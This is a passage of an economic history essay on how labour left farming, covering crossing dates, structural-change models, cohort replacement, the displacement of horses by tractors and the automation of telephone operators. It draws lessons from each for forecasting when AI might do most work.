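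One likely reason is that historians used to underestimate how many country people did something other than farm. In 1800, 71% of people in England and Wales lived outside towns, but only about half of those lived from farming. The rest included weavers, carpenters, innkeepers and servants. Anyone who assumes that most villagers farmed will date the crossing much too late. The page with Rioux's figures also lists 94% of the English as living in cities by 1910, which looks more like the share outside farming.

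Allen allowed for rural industry but had to guess how much there was in earlier centuries. Those estimates put the English half mark at about 1725, between Rioux's date and the Cambridge one. Better evidence can also make a country look more agricultural, as in France, where Litvine finds more people in farming in the 18th century than earlier historians did.

### Two centuries or two decades

The speed of a country's move out of farming can be measured by how long farming took to fall from 60% to 40% of work, or from 50% to 25%. The table gives both durations where there is enough evidence. The English figures come from the Cambridge series and are for men.

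| Country | From 60% to 40% | From 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 197 years (1625–1822) | 179 years (1683–1862) |
| Netherlands | 200 years (1500–1700) | More than 270 years |
| France | 64 years (1844–1908) | 73 years (1877–1950) |
| Germany | About 42 years (1845–87) | – |
| United States | – | 40 years (1880–1920) |
| Japan | 52 years (1904–56) | 40 years (1927–67) |
| South Korea | – | Less than 33 years |
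| China | 20 years (1988–2008) | About 19 years (2000–19) |

The German figure is rough because it combines a starting point for Prussia with a later one for Germany. China's second figure relies on CORE Econ, which puts farming at 25% of the labour force in 2019. *Business Cycle during Structural Change* (Storesletten, Zilibotti and Zhao, 2019) puts it at about a third, which would mean China had not yet halved its share.

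Even so, China's farming share fell from 60% to 40% about ten times as fast as England's. South Korea's fell from roughly half to 10.6% in at most about 33 years, while the share among men in England and Wales took about 228 years to fall from half to 11%.

Later countries could copy what earlier ones had spent generations working out. Japan bought its cotton-spinning technology from Manchester and its silk-reeling machinery from Italy and France. It could adapt what it copied, and its cotton firms chose a type of spinning machine that used more labour, which was cheap there. Countries could also import food. According to Litvine, France imported 12.5 times as much food in 1880 as in 1850, which helps explain why its farming share fell.

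To estimate how much copying mattered inside the United States, Eckert and Peters built a model of 495 local areas in which farmers and manufacturers can adopt techniques from elsewhere, more easily from places nearby. When they switch off this adoption, the model still matches the national fall in farming, but rural areas industrialise more slowly and their wages fall behind. In reality, wages rose fastest in the farming areas between 1880 and 1920. About 80% of the national fall in farming happened within local areas, as factories and other work came to places where people used to farm.

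This evidence is about regions of one country, which shared a language, a currency and a legal system. Countries have often changed slowly even when they could copy others. India's farming share stayed at about 75% from 1890 to 1940, long after Manchester's cotton mills had mechanised. Japan borrowed Western technology from the 1870s, but its income per person was 47% of the average for twelve Western European countries in both 1874 and 1955. Its economy then boomed, and its farming share fell from 49% in 1950 to 20% in 1970.

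The farming share can also rise again. In Hu's figures, Sri Lanka's rose from 24% in 2001 to 33% in 2010. Storesletten and colleagues find that Chinese workers left farming faster in booms and that the movement stalled in recessions, so the business cycle may make a country near 50% cross a few years earlier or later.

### What a crossing predicts

A country's farming share is a good guide to how rich it is. Wingender found a correlation of 0.9 between farming's share of employment and income per person across 158 countries in 2000, with poorer countries having larger shares. Wingender also notes that every country that failed to move out of farming has remained poor.

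The date of the crossing is a much worse guide to when growth starts. Japan's income per person grew by 0.2% a year between 1721 and 1846 and by 1.2% a year between 1874 and 1913, so growth had picked up decades before its first crossing. Its years of roughly 8% growth came after its second crossing. The United States was already growing by around 2% a year when it crossed in 1880. England crossed about a century before the factories.

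As in England, the number of farm workers elsewhere could keep rising after a country crossed the half mark. Our World in Data dates the peak in the number of American farm workers to about 1911, some 30 years after the US crossed it. Worldwide, the number peaked in 2001, at about 1.06 billion, at least a decade after the world as a whole crossed it.

In other countries, the number of people or households in farming stayed nearly level for long periods. France had 8.7 million people in farming and related work in 1806 and 8 million in 1906, while their share of the workforce fell from 67% to about 40%. Japan had about 5.5 million farm households in both 1874 and 1940. Someone who expected people to start leaving the land in large numbers when farming's share of the workforce fell to half would usually have been decades too early.

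### Crossing without an industrial revolution

A country's farming share can fall below half and then stop falling, as it did in the Netherlands. The Dutch share reached about 40% by 1700 and was still about 40% in 1800. In the 1849 census, 45% of men worked in farming, which suggests that the share may even have risen. Dutch wages were high by European standards throughout, and the country had productive farms and large towns. But Belgium, where about half of workers still farmed in 1846, took up factory industry before the Netherlands did.

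Whether the Dutch had industrialised depends partly on the definition. Our World in Data counts the Netherlands among the early industrialisers because manufacturing, including work done by hand, made up over 30% of its output in the first half of the 19th century. *Terminology*, by INCHOS, an international network of historians who study occupations, complains that authors use "industrialisation" in very different ways, sometimes even within their own work.

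The Italian city-states are a more extreme case because whether they crossed the half mark depends on where the border is drawn. If 80% of country people farm and nobody in the towns does, farming falls below half only when more than 37.5% of the population lives in towns. A small state made up mostly of one large city could easily exceed that. In Italy as a whole, about 22% of people lived in towns in 1500, and 62% of the population was in farming, according to Allen's figures.

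Italy as a whole then kept roughly 60% of its workers in farming until at least 1901, about four centuries after the first city-states had probably crossed the half mark. Population growth pushed down Italian wages over the early modern period, and Allen describes Italy and Spain as going from some of Europe's most successful economies to some of its least successful. Someone in Venice in 1500 who expected industrial society to follow soon would have been wrong about both Venice and Italy.

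### A single worldwide date

The world as a whole crossed the farming half mark before 1991, but the Netherlands and England had crossed it centuries earlier. The two most populous countries crossed later, China in 2000 and India around 2011. In 2000, farming employed 38% of workers worldwide, 1.5% in Britain, 2.6% in the United States and 65% in Vietnam. Forecasts often give one date for when AI will do most work, which could hide similar differences between countries.

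National dates also hide regional differences. When farming's share of employment in the United States was 50% in 1880, a fifth of the country's workers lived in areas where it was still 80%, and another fifth in areas where it was already down to 10%.

A worldwide date for AI therefore needs a rule for combining countries. If every worker counts equally, the date depends heavily on Asia, where most of the world's workers live. If the forecast is about the first country where AI does most of the work, the right farming comparison is the Netherlands in the 1580s or 1590s, roughly four centuries before the world average crossed the half mark.

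The farming record also suggests forecasting when a country starts to change separately from how long the change takes. Later countries changed much faster, but many started very late. The 20 years it took China's farming share to fall from 60% to 40% would be a poor guide to when AI will do most work in a country that has barely begun to use it.

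## Economic models of why labour left farming

Economists mostly explain the fall in farming's share of work by two changes. Each farmer produced more food while demand for food grew slowly, and work outside farming came to pay better. A forecaster trying to explain why the share fell ten times as fast in China as in England, or why it sometimes stopped falling, needs a model of how these changes combine.

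### From better harvests to fewer farmers

If each farmer starts producing twice as much, farming needs fewer workers unless people also want twice as much food. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, a pattern known as Engel's law. *Accounting for Structural Change* (Dennis and İşcan, 2007) reports that food spending per person in the United States rose almost continuously through the 20th century, while food's share of all spending kept falling.

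If demand for food rises by only 30% while output per farmer doubles, farming needs 1.3 ÷ 2, or 65%, of its former workers. A country where 60% of workers farmed would then need only 39% of its workers to farm. Until the surplus farmers leave, they and the others grow more food than people want to buy, so food gets cheaper compared with other goods and some farmers could earn more doing something else. Higher productivity in workshops and factories can also raise pay there and draw people off the land.

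Population growth changes the number of farm workers but not this logic. If the population in the example also grows by half, total demand for food rises to 1.95 times its old level (1.3 × 1.5). Farming then needs 97.5% of its former workers, so hardly anyone has to leave, but its share of the larger workforce still falls to 39%. With slightly faster population growth, the number of farm workers would have risen, as it did in England.

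Food imports release more workers from farming. If the country in the example buys a fifth of its food abroad, its own farms have to supply only 1.04 times what they used to, and they need 52% of their former workers instead of 65%. The Netherlands relied on grain from the Baltic, but in England, according to Shaw-Taylor (2026) in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, imports became a major part of the diet only after 1851, so the earlier fall in farming's share is clear evidence that each farm worker was producing more.

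### Push and pull

Economists call it labour push when better farming releases workers, and labour pull when better industry attracts them. Both lower farming's share of work and output and raise wages in town and country, so these trends cannot show which is at work. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011), in *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, used prices to tell them apart. The price of food relative to manufactured goods falls if farming improves faster than industry, and rises if industry improves faster.

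Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009), in *Structural Change out of Agriculture*, an earlier version of the study, set out the model in full. In its simplest case, where output in each sector is proportional to the number of workers, the equations give farming's share of the labour force as

s = (a + γ/A + aμ/M) ÷ (1 + a)

Here A is output per worker in farming, M is output per worker everywhere else, γ is the minimum amount of food a person needs, and a is the weight people give to food beyond that minimum. Finally, μ is the amount of non-farm goods and services that people provide for themselves at home, such as washing clothes by hand.

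If a is 0.1 and γ/A and aμ/M are both 0.28, 60% of people farm. Doubling farm productivity halves γ/A and cuts the share to 47%, because feeding everyone the minimum takes fewer workers. Doubling productivity elsewhere halves aμ/M and also cuts the share to 47%, because as people get richer, what they make at home matters less and they buy more from industry. But the price of manufactured goods relative to food, which is A/M in this case, doubles in the first example and halves in the second. In this formula, labour push depends on Engel's law, because if people had no minimum need for food, γ would be zero and better farming would not move anyone off the land.

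In the price test, a fall in the price of manufactured goods relative to food is good evidence that industry was improving faster than farming, but a small rise could mean that either sector was improving faster. This is because each extra worker in the full model may add less output than the last, and equal progress in both sectors can then make manufactured goods slightly more expensive relative to food.

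Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke studied 12 industrialised countries since the 19th century. They found that labour left farming mainly because of the pull of rising industrial productivity until 1920, and mainly because of the push of rising farm productivity after 1960. Pull also mattered more in countries at an early stage of the move out of farming.

The United States fits this pattern well. The relative price of manufactured goods fell steadily until 1918 and rose after the Second World War. Direct estimates of productivity are consistent with these price changes. Between 1820 and 1948, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster outside farming than in farming, but from 1948 to 2002 it grew faster in farming, at 1.7% a year compared with 1.4%. Tractors and hybrid maize spread rapidly in the later period.

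Japan and South Korea don't fit the dates. The relative price of manufactured goods fell by 2.4% a year in Japan between 1960 and 1990 and by 3.3% a year in South Korea between 1965 and 2005, which points to strong pull long after 1960. Labour also left farming faster in these two countries than in any others in the sample, so how far a country has moved out of farming may be a better guide to the strength of pull than the date.

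Dennis and İşcan explain the American decline differently. They agree that productivity grew faster outside farming in the 19th century, but find that this slowed the move off the land. In their model, people don't readily substitute other goods for food, so cheaper manufactures do little to reduce demand for food, and farming still needs many workers to meet that demand when its productivity grows slowly. They attribute most of the decline in farming's share of labour until at least the 1960s to Engel's law. Faster productivity growth in farming became an important separate cause only in the second half of the 20th century.

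Two models applied to much the same productivity record can imply opposite conclusions about whether progress in industry sped up or slowed the exit from farming, if they make different assumptions about what people buy. This is a serious problem for applying the mechanism to another technology, because the effect depends on how demand responds, which is hard to know in advance.

Dennis and İşcan also checked whether part of the decline came only from a change in how work was classified. Nineteenth-century American farmers made and repaired many things themselves, and when specialist firms took over that work, statisticians stopped counting it as farming. They found that this effect was small. Falling barriers to moving between jobs also contributed to the decline, but only for a time.

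### Rising wages in farming regions

Even as workers left farming in the United States, wages in the areas that depended on it most began to catch up with those in the cities, according to Eckert and Peters. In 1880, wages in the industrial areas were nearly twice those in the most agricultural ones. Over the next 40 years, wages in the most agricultural areas grew 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster than in the cities.

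These wages come from factory payrolls because county-level figures for farm pay are not available. They are direct evidence that factory work in farming areas was becoming better paid, as labour pull requires. The conclusion that farmers gained as much relies on the model's assumption that average earnings are the same in both kinds of work.

In the model, most of the wage gains in the farming areas came from copying better farming methods from elsewhere. On its own, this would have kept more people in farming, because these areas could sell their crops to the rest of the country. People moved into other work because the areas' factories were also catching up with factories elsewhere.

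This does not always happen when an industry shrinks. Many prosperous American manufacturing towns declined from about 1980, when manufacturing employment began to fall steeply. Eckert and Peters suggest that the current shift towards services is widening the gaps between regions, perhaps because methods spread more slowly in services than they did in farming and manufacturing.

### A share that falls at a constant rate

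*On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a much simpler model to derive a formula in which the farming share falls by the same percentage every year. A forecaster could use this formula directly.

The model economy can produce a single good in two ways. The first, named after Thomas Malthus, represents farming. It uses land as well as labour, and because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before. The second, named after the economist Robert Solow, uses only labour, and each extra worker adds the same amount.

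At first the Solow technology is so unproductive that everyone works on the land. It improves until a worker could produce as much with it as the last worker adds on the land, and people then begin to leave. From that date they leave just fast enough to keep an extra worker equally productive in both. If productivity and population grow at steady rates, the farming share falls at a steady rate too:

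g = z/α + n − f(1 − α)/α

In this equation, g is the yearly rate at which the farming share declines, z is productivity growth in the Solow technology, f is productivity growth in farming and n is population growth. α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the output added by each extra farm worker falls. If α is 0.5, z is 1.5%, f is 1% and n is 0.5%, the farming share falls by 2.5% a year.

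If productivity growth in farming then rises to 2%, the decline slows to 1.5% a year. Better farming keeps people on the land, which is the reverse of labour push. This happens because the model has only one good, and so no Engel's law. People never have enough of what farmers produce, so more productive farming makes it worth keeping more workers there.

The rate at which the farming share declines also determines how quickly growth in income per person rises from a low starting point towards its long-run rate, z. The gap between current growth and z shrinks each year by about the same percentage as the farming share does. z cannot be estimated from the farming share alone.

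Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimated g from recent employment figures and compared it with an estimate from more than a century of income data. In the United States, the farming share has fallen by about 3.1% a year since 1949, which implies that 96.9% of the growth gap should remain after each year. The income data imply 97.7%. For the United Kingdom, the employment figures imply 97.9% and the income data imply 99.7%.

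They describe these as close matches, but small differences between numbers near 100% add up over time. At 97.9% a year the gap halves in about 33 years, and at 99.7% it takes about 230. The American halving times, 22 and 30 years, are much closer to each other. The match is also poor for some of the other countries they examined, such as Switzerland and Rwanda. They left out eight countries where the farming share had been rising, because the formula would put the start of those countries' transitions in the future.

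They also extended the recent trend backwards to the year when the farming share would have been 100%, which the model treats as the start of the transition. This gives 1875 for the United States and 1812 for the United Kingdom, and income did grow faster after those dates. But the dates are far too late to mark when people began to leave farming. Half of American workers were already outside farming in 1880, and more than half of English men were by 1812. For the Netherlands the method gives 1861, more than 250 years after the Dutch farming share fell below half.

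### The formula as a forecasting tool

The constant-rate model can be written as

s(t) = s0 · exp(−gt)

where s0 is the farming share at the start and s(t) is the share t years later. To find g from two figures, take the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second and divide it by the number of years between them. In the United States the share fell from 50% to 25% in the 40 years from 1880, so g was about 1.7% a year. For men in England and Wales, it was about 0.35% a year from 1701 to 1851 and 1.6% from 1851 to 1911.

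The 0.35% is an average over periods with very different rates. The share fell by about 0.15% a year from 1701 to 1761, by 0.04% a year from 1761 to 1813–20, and by 1.2% a year over roughly the next three decades.

The American rate of decline was not constant either. The share of workers in farming was 73% in 1800 and fell by an average of about 0.5% a year until 1880. Between 1920 and 1954 it fell by an average of about 3% a year, reaching 9%. In their wider sample, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke found an average fall of 0.8% a year before 1939 and 3.8% afterwards. The formula describes the later decline fairly well, but the early decline was much slower.

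The table shows how well forecasters in England would have done if they had known Shaw-Taylor's current estimates of the share of men in farming and assumed that the share would keep changing at the same rate as since the previous estimate. It uses 1817 as the date for the 1813–20 figure.

| Forecast made in | Recent rate of decline | Year forecast | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
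| 1701 | 0.31% a year | 1761 | 39% | 43% |
| 1761 | 0.15% a year | 1817 | 40% | 42% |
| 1761 | 0.15% a year | 1851 | 38% | 28% |
| 1817 | 0.04% a year | 1851 | 41% | 28% |
| 1851 | 1.19% a year | 1911 | 14% | 11% |

A forecaster in 1761 would have missed the plateau that lasted until about 1815. The table shows an error of only two points for 1817, but a more careful forecaster who used the whole record since 1601 would have predicted 37%, which is further off. Both would have greatly underestimated the fall after the plateau. A forecaster in 1817, relying on half a century of near-stability, would have made the largest error, just before the country's fastest fall up to that time.

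Knowing the theory behind the formula would not have helped a forecaster in 1761 much. England's population grew faster after 1760 than before, and Shaw-Taylor finds that new technology was raising manufacturing productivity at the same time. In Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's model, both changes should have sped up the move out of farming. The model can produce a plateau only if farming's productivity growth rose enough to offset them, and nobody could have known then whether it would.

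A projection for the United States from 1920 gives a similar result. At 1.7% a year, farming would have employed just over 6% of workers in 2000, but it employed about 2.5%.

### Nothing changes at 50%

In all of these models, the same rule applies whether the share is above or below half. With the constant-rate formula, a fall from 80% to 40% takes as long as one from 50% to 25%. At the American rate of 1.7% a year, the annual drop shrinks smoothly from about 1.4 percentage points when the share is 80% to 0.9 points at 50% and 0.3 points at 20%.

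Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's model has a threshold at a farming share of 100%, when the first workers leave farming and growth starts to rise. Someone who waited for the share to reach 50% would have missed the threshold by decades. If the share fell at 2.5% a year, the delay would be 28 years.

Eckert and Peters's work comes closest to identifying a special point in farming's share of employment. Between 1880 and 1920, that share fell most in areas where it had started at an intermediate level. It typically fell by 22 percentage points in an area that started with 60% of its workers in farming, and by less in the most industrial areas and, to some extent, the most rural ones. In their model, a given improvement in manufacturing relative to farming moves the most workers when both sectors are already large. With their values for the United States, the effect is strongest at a farming share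 of about 53%.

The peak is broad. At farming shares of 30% and 75%, the same improvement would still move about 80% as many workers as it does at the peak. This gives a forecaster reason to expect the fastest change somewhere in the middle, but no reason to treat 50% as a tipping point.

### What the mechanism needs

Workers leave a sector that is becoming more productive only if demand for its product grows more slowly than output per worker. In the opening example, output per farmer doubled and demand rose by 30%. If demand had risen by 150%, farming would have needed 125% of its former workers. Food meets this condition because people want to eat only so much.

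A country that exports food can avoid the limit. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke note that in a small country selling at world prices, workers would move into farming as farming improved. They think this mattered little for the countries they studied, since even the United States, the main grain exporter of the late 19th century, sold less than 10% of its grain abroad. The limit therefore applies to the whole market a sector can sell to, which may be much larger than one country.

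The other condition is that people who leave farming have other productive work to do. These models assume this instead of explaining it. In Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's model, any number of workers can use the Solow technology without becoming less productive, and Dennis and İşcan assume that everyone has a job. Such models cannot show what would happen if machines also took over the other work, as AI might.

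According to Shaw-Taylor, the workers English farming no longer needed during the Industrial Revolution went mainly into services. Manufacturing took in few of them because machines increasingly allowed its output to grow without a larger share of the workforce. If services had been mechanised as quickly as cotton-spinning, it is much less clear where these workers would have gone.

The Great Depression shows that farming's share of employment can rise when other work disappears. In the United States, the share fell continuously from 1800 to 2000 except in those years. It rose for a while in the 1930s, when city jobs were scarce and productivity across the economy was down, by an estimated 14% between 1929 and 1934.

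## How fast workers and horses were displaced

Most models of why labour left farming don't distinguish between a farmer who takes a factory job at 45 and a farmer's daughter who never farms. Both lower the farming share by the same amount, but only the farmer has to give up one kind of work and learn another. How painful the change was depends heavily on which was more common.

### Leaving farming or never starting

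Economists distinguish workers who left farming from those who never started by following cohorts, groups of people born in the same year or decade. If 50% of men born in 1940 farmed in 1970 but only 40% did in 1990, some of them left. If only 20% of men born in 1965 farmed in 1990, compared with 40% of the older cohort, the younger men had mostly never started farming.

Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, measured the decline in farming using censuses and labour force surveys from 52 countries, covering 27 years on average. They studied men aged 25 to 59 and left out women because in many countries too few women had jobs to give reliable figures. The share of men in farming fell by 2.11% a year on average, but within a given cohort it fell by only 0.92% a year. The remaining 56% of the decline came from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

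Part of that 56% may reflect age, since older men find it harder to change work. To allow for this, Porzio and colleagues estimated that each cohort would have left farming at 1.32% a year if men of every age had moved as readily as those around 29. This estimate implies that lasting differences between cohorts account for 38% of the decline, and that the difficulty of moving later in life slowed the exit within cohorts by about 30%.

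Countries varied a lot around these averages. In Brazil, many men left farming during their working lives. In Indonesia, hardly any did, and the farming share fell because a smaller share of each new cohort farmed.

*Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, Vindas Quesada's 2019 doctoral thesis, gives new cohorts an even larger role. The relevant chapter, written with the economists Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman, covers both men and women, and its American data run from 1870 to 2010.

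| Study | Who is counted | Share of farming's decline due to new cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Porzio and colleagues | Men aged 25–59, 52 countries | 56% |
| Porzio and colleagues, allowing for age | Men aged 25–59, 52 countries | 38% |
| Vindas Quesada | Workers in the United States | 71% |
| Vindas Quesada | Workers in 59 other countries | 66% |

The higher figures are not adjusted for age and come from a different method, so the two studies don't really conflict. Either way, much of the decline did not require any adult to change jobs.

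Farming seems to be unusual in having shrunk mainly because young people stayed away. New cohorts account for only 36% of the change in American manufacturing's share of employment, which rose and later fell, and for 41% of the change in services. A forecaster who expected other kinds of work to shrink as farming did would probably underestimate how many adults have to move to other kinds of work.

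Most of the adults who did move were young. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017), an earlier version of the research in the thesis, found that half of the movement within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by 40. The later version suggests that this is because fewer people work at older ages, not because people stop adapting in middle age. If the size of each age group is ignored, movement between sectors declines until about age 40 or 50 and then rises again. Some of the late movement may not involve anyone changing jobs, since a cohort's farming share also falls if its farmers retire before its other workers.

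### How much schooling mattered

Young people may have avoided farming because they had spent much longer at school. *Does Schooling Cause Structural Transformation?* (Porzio and Santangelo, 2019) reports that an average 25-year-old man had less than four years of schooling in 1950 and almost nine and a half in 2010.

Porzio and colleagues found that when a cohort averaged a year more schooling than the national trend predicted, about 10% fewer of its members farmed. The extra schooling may not have caused this difference, because parents may keep their children in school when they expect office jobs to be plentiful. Porzio and colleagues therefore collected 33 reforms of compulsory education and 77 political events, such as wars and independence, that could have changed how long children stayed in school regardless of the jobs their parents expected.

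Mozambique is the clearest example. Schooling stagnated for children who reached school age during the war of independence from Portugal, between 1964 and 1975, and as adults they were more likely to farm than the earlier trend implied. After independence, the new government expanded education, and the next cohorts moved away from farming faster. The same pattern holds across all the events. Using only the reforms gives a higher estimate of the effect of a year of schooling, about 16–17%, but the reforms predict schooling too weakly for this estimate to be reliable.

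In Porzio and Rossi's model, the growth of human capital (the skills and knowledge people bring to work) accounts for about 40% of the exit from farming if prices stay fixed. But when people leave the land, food prices and farm wages rise, so some of the others stay. *Human capital growth* (Porzio and Rossi, 2022), a summary of the research, puts the contribution at 20% after adjusting for this. They also found that about half of the growth in human capital was a response to farming's falling need for workers. That would leave roughly a tenth of the exit explained by schooling and other skills that grew for independent reasons.

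The American evidence also suggests that education played a modest role. Vindas Quesada's chapter sorts workers into 16 groups by sex, marital status and level of education, and finds that changes in the size of these groups explain only 10% of farming's decline in the United States. Four broad levels of education will miss improvements in what schools taught, but those improvements seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between the 10% explained by these groups and the 71% explained by cohorts. A likelier reason the young led the move out of farming is that they had the least to lose by choosing other work.

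### An unexpected speed-up

In the thesis's model of that choice, workers pick a sector when they start their careers and can switch later only by giving up working time to retrain. The model matches the data only if the time given up rises steeply with age. Otherwise its older workers drift back into farming and manufacturing near the end of their careers, which real workers did not do.

In the model, retraining costs speed up the move out of farming. Young people know that switching later will be expensive, so they go into services early, before pay there has risen. Retraining costs mostly affect wages and have very little effect on the number of people in each sector.

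This depends on people seeing the change coming. In another run, productivity growth in farming and manufacturing suddenly becomes 50% faster, which frees workers from both sectors sooner than anyone had planned for. More young people enter services, which lowers wages there. They can expect to make up the loss later in their careers, but older service workers cannot, and some of these older workers would have been better off in the shrinking sectors. Counting the people who lose their jobs would miss the older service workers, because they were in the growing sector all along.

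The model still finds a job for everyone, so wages are the only thing that can go wrong.

### When fewer people work at all

In many developing countries, total employment has fallen as farming shrank. *Structural Change and Jobless Development* (Ohnsorge, Rogerson and Xie, 2026) covers 48 mostly developing economies from 1990 to 2018. Where a smaller share of the population farmed, a smaller share worked, and total employment fell substantially early in development.

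Farming's share of workers can hide a fall in total employment, as an invented country shows. Of every 100 people of working age, 50 farm and 20 do other work, so farming has 71% of all workers. A generation later, 20 farm and 42 do other work. Farming's share has fallen to 32%, well below the half mark, and the number of other jobs has more than doubled. But only 62 of every 100 people now work, down from 70.

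According to seminar notes on the paper, *Structural Change and Jobless Development* explains the fall in employment rates with a model in which people who can feed themselves with less work at first choose to work less. Later, rising productivity outside farming makes work there more rewarding, and employment rates in different countries converge. If this is right, part of the fall is a benefit of getting richer. Some of it may also come from teenagers staying in school, since the working-age population in these figures starts at 15.

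Choice is unlikely to be the full explanation, because employment rates have moved in opposite directions in countries with similar growth. Ohnsorge, Rogerson and Xie (2024), in *Jobless Development*, compare South Korea from 1965 to 1987 with India from 1990 to 2018. Output per worker roughly quadrupled in both, but the employment rate rose a lot in South Korea and fell a lot in India. In 1960 India's rate was about 27% higher than South Korea's, and by 2019 it was about 24% lower.

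Employment rates differ between countries much more for women than for men. Where women have fewer legal protections, fewer of them are employed, and men's employment is no higher. These correlations don't show what the laws caused. A causal link is plausible, though, because a woman who works on a family farm counts as employed, but no longer does if her household moves to a city where employers won't hire her or she has nobody to look after her children.

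In the United States, by contrast, routine occupations, which consist mostly of repetitive procedures, lost 28% of their share of employment between 1968 and 2018. Vindas Quesada shows that the share of the population in these jobs stayed flat for most of those years. Their share of employment fell mainly because people who had not been working, many of them women, took other kinds of jobs. Over the same period, the proportion of people aged 25 to 65 without work fell from 33% to 22%.

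A forecaster therefore needs to count people without jobs as well as the workers in each occupation.

### The tractor

American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920, about four per farm. In *What steam power and generative AI have in common* (2024), the economist David Deming asks why there were still so many when the first practical steam engine dated from 1712 and inventors had built steam engines for ploughing by the 1830s.

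Early steam-powered farm machines could weigh over 30,000 pounds (14 tonnes), broke down easily and cost more than a small farmer could afford. Farmers could buy steam-powered threshers and other machines, but they still needed horses to pull them. As long as a farmer needed horses for one job, he had to feed them all year, so mechanising the other jobs saved him little.

Petrol engines made tractors lighter, cheaper and more versatile. The Fordson, which Henry Ford released in 1917, weighed a few thousand pounds, cost under $1,000 and could do many jobs. Annual production rose from about 6,000 in 1918 to 99,000 in 1926. Manufacturers later added rubber tyres, power lifts and better ways of attaching a plough, and settled on a standard design in the late 1930s.

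Between 1930 and 1960, farming fell from 20% to 6% of American employment, and the number of working horses and mules on farms fell from nearly 20 million to under 3 million. The number of farms halved, and output per hour of human work quadrupled.

The people who remained in farming ended up with very different incomes. Farm households now have a higher median income than American households overall, and those who own large farms are rich. Poor seasonal migrants do much of the work that machines still can't do, such as picking delicate fruit.

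### Why horses had nowhere to go

Farmhands replaced by tractors could learn to work in factories, shops or offices, and their children could do so even more easily. Horses could supply only strength, and engines were replacing that on farms, in city streets and in armies at about the same time.

Horses could not stay in work by becoming cheaper, because the wage at which people would have kept using them all no longer paid for their feed. Gregory Clark makes this point in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), noting that the number of working horses in England peaked as late as 1901, at 3.25 million. If a tractor does a horse's daily work for 50 cents and the horse eats 80 cents' worth of oats and hay, no owner will keep the horse for work. Owners also controlled breeding, so they could reduce the number of horses.

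The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that people might be displaced as horses had been. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and he predicted that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would also diminish.

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, revived the comparison in a short essay called *Horses* (2025). Jones's main point is that horses kept their work for most of the two centuries in which engines steadily improved, then disappeared quickly once engines were good enough to replace them. Jones says that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. That is too fast, since Deming's figures for farms show a fall of about 85% over 30 years, but the long delay and the steep drop are real.

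Jones then gives the example of a task from his or her own job, which was to answer questions from new colleagues. A small group handled thousands of these a month. About six months after Anthropic's AI model Claude became good enough to answer some of them, 80% of the questions had stopped coming. Jones kept the job and had other work to do, unlike a horse, whose whole job was pulling.

The comparison with horses is useful mainly because it removes a common source of reassurance, the fact that two centuries of machines have not put humans out of work. An observer in 1900 could have said the same about horses, after almost two centuries of steam engines. A long record of steady employment shows that machines have so far left workers something valuable to do, but not that they always will.

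Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied to Leontief in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), where they argued that people, unlike horses, want the company of other people and will pay for it, in care, sport or the theatre. People can also own the machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce.

People's property and votes could keep them fed and comfortable even if nobody wanted to hire them, but would not keep them in work. A preference for human company does preserve some jobs, as racing and riding did for horses, but it would prevent the displacement of most workers only if such jobs could employ most adults.

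Another reply is that people can do far more kinds of work than horses could. This is why displaced workers found other jobs when farming shrank, and it is the strongest reason to expect them to do so again. How much it protects them depends on how many of those kinds of work AI can do more cheaply. If AI remains much worse than people at a large and valuable group of tasks, displaced workers can move into that work, as farmhands moved into other sectors. If AI becomes cheaper at nearly everything, workers are closer to the position of the horse, and their wages depend on whether new technology raises the value of human work faster than AI lowers it.

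Deming thought in 2024 that AI was still at the steam stage. Trials had found that chatbots made office workers about 20–25% more productive at certain tasks, whereas productivity in American farming rose by about 300% between 1930 and 1960. Those trials tested early chatbots, so the 20–25% figure is out of date. The comparison also supports Jones's case as much as Deming's, because one would expect a modest early effect before a steep drop.

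### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are a better test of what happens to people, because their job almost vanished overnight in many cities. Connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early 20th century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network.

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the effects of automating telephone exchanges in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Because AT&T converted cities at different times, they could compare women in places that had just switched with similar women in places that had not. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so they used family trees compiled by genealogists to follow individual operators from one census to the next.

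They found no fall in overall employment among women who reached working age after the switch. Most operator jobs had gone, but these women found work as typists and secretaries, or in restaurants and other services. Some of these were new kinds of jobs.

The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working at all than operators in cities that had kept manual exchanges, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

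This fits the evidence from farming, where new cohorts did much of the adjusting. It also shows that a city's employment figures could look healthy ten years after the switch even though many of the women who had lost their jobs had never recovered. The cohort studies can't show this because they compare groups rather than follow individuals.

The operators' experience may not generalise far, because they were a small part of the workforce and offices were hiring large numbers of young women at the time.

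### How long adoption has taken

Telephone switching also shows how slowly companies can adopt a technology that works. Inventors had developed mechanical switches by the 1890s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross report that AT&T took most of a century to mechanise this one function, partly because so many of its other systems, from equipment to billing, had developed around operators.

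Deming's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* (2024) cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn on 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a new technology about 45 years after its invention. The delay has shortened over time, which Deming attributes to globalisation and better education.

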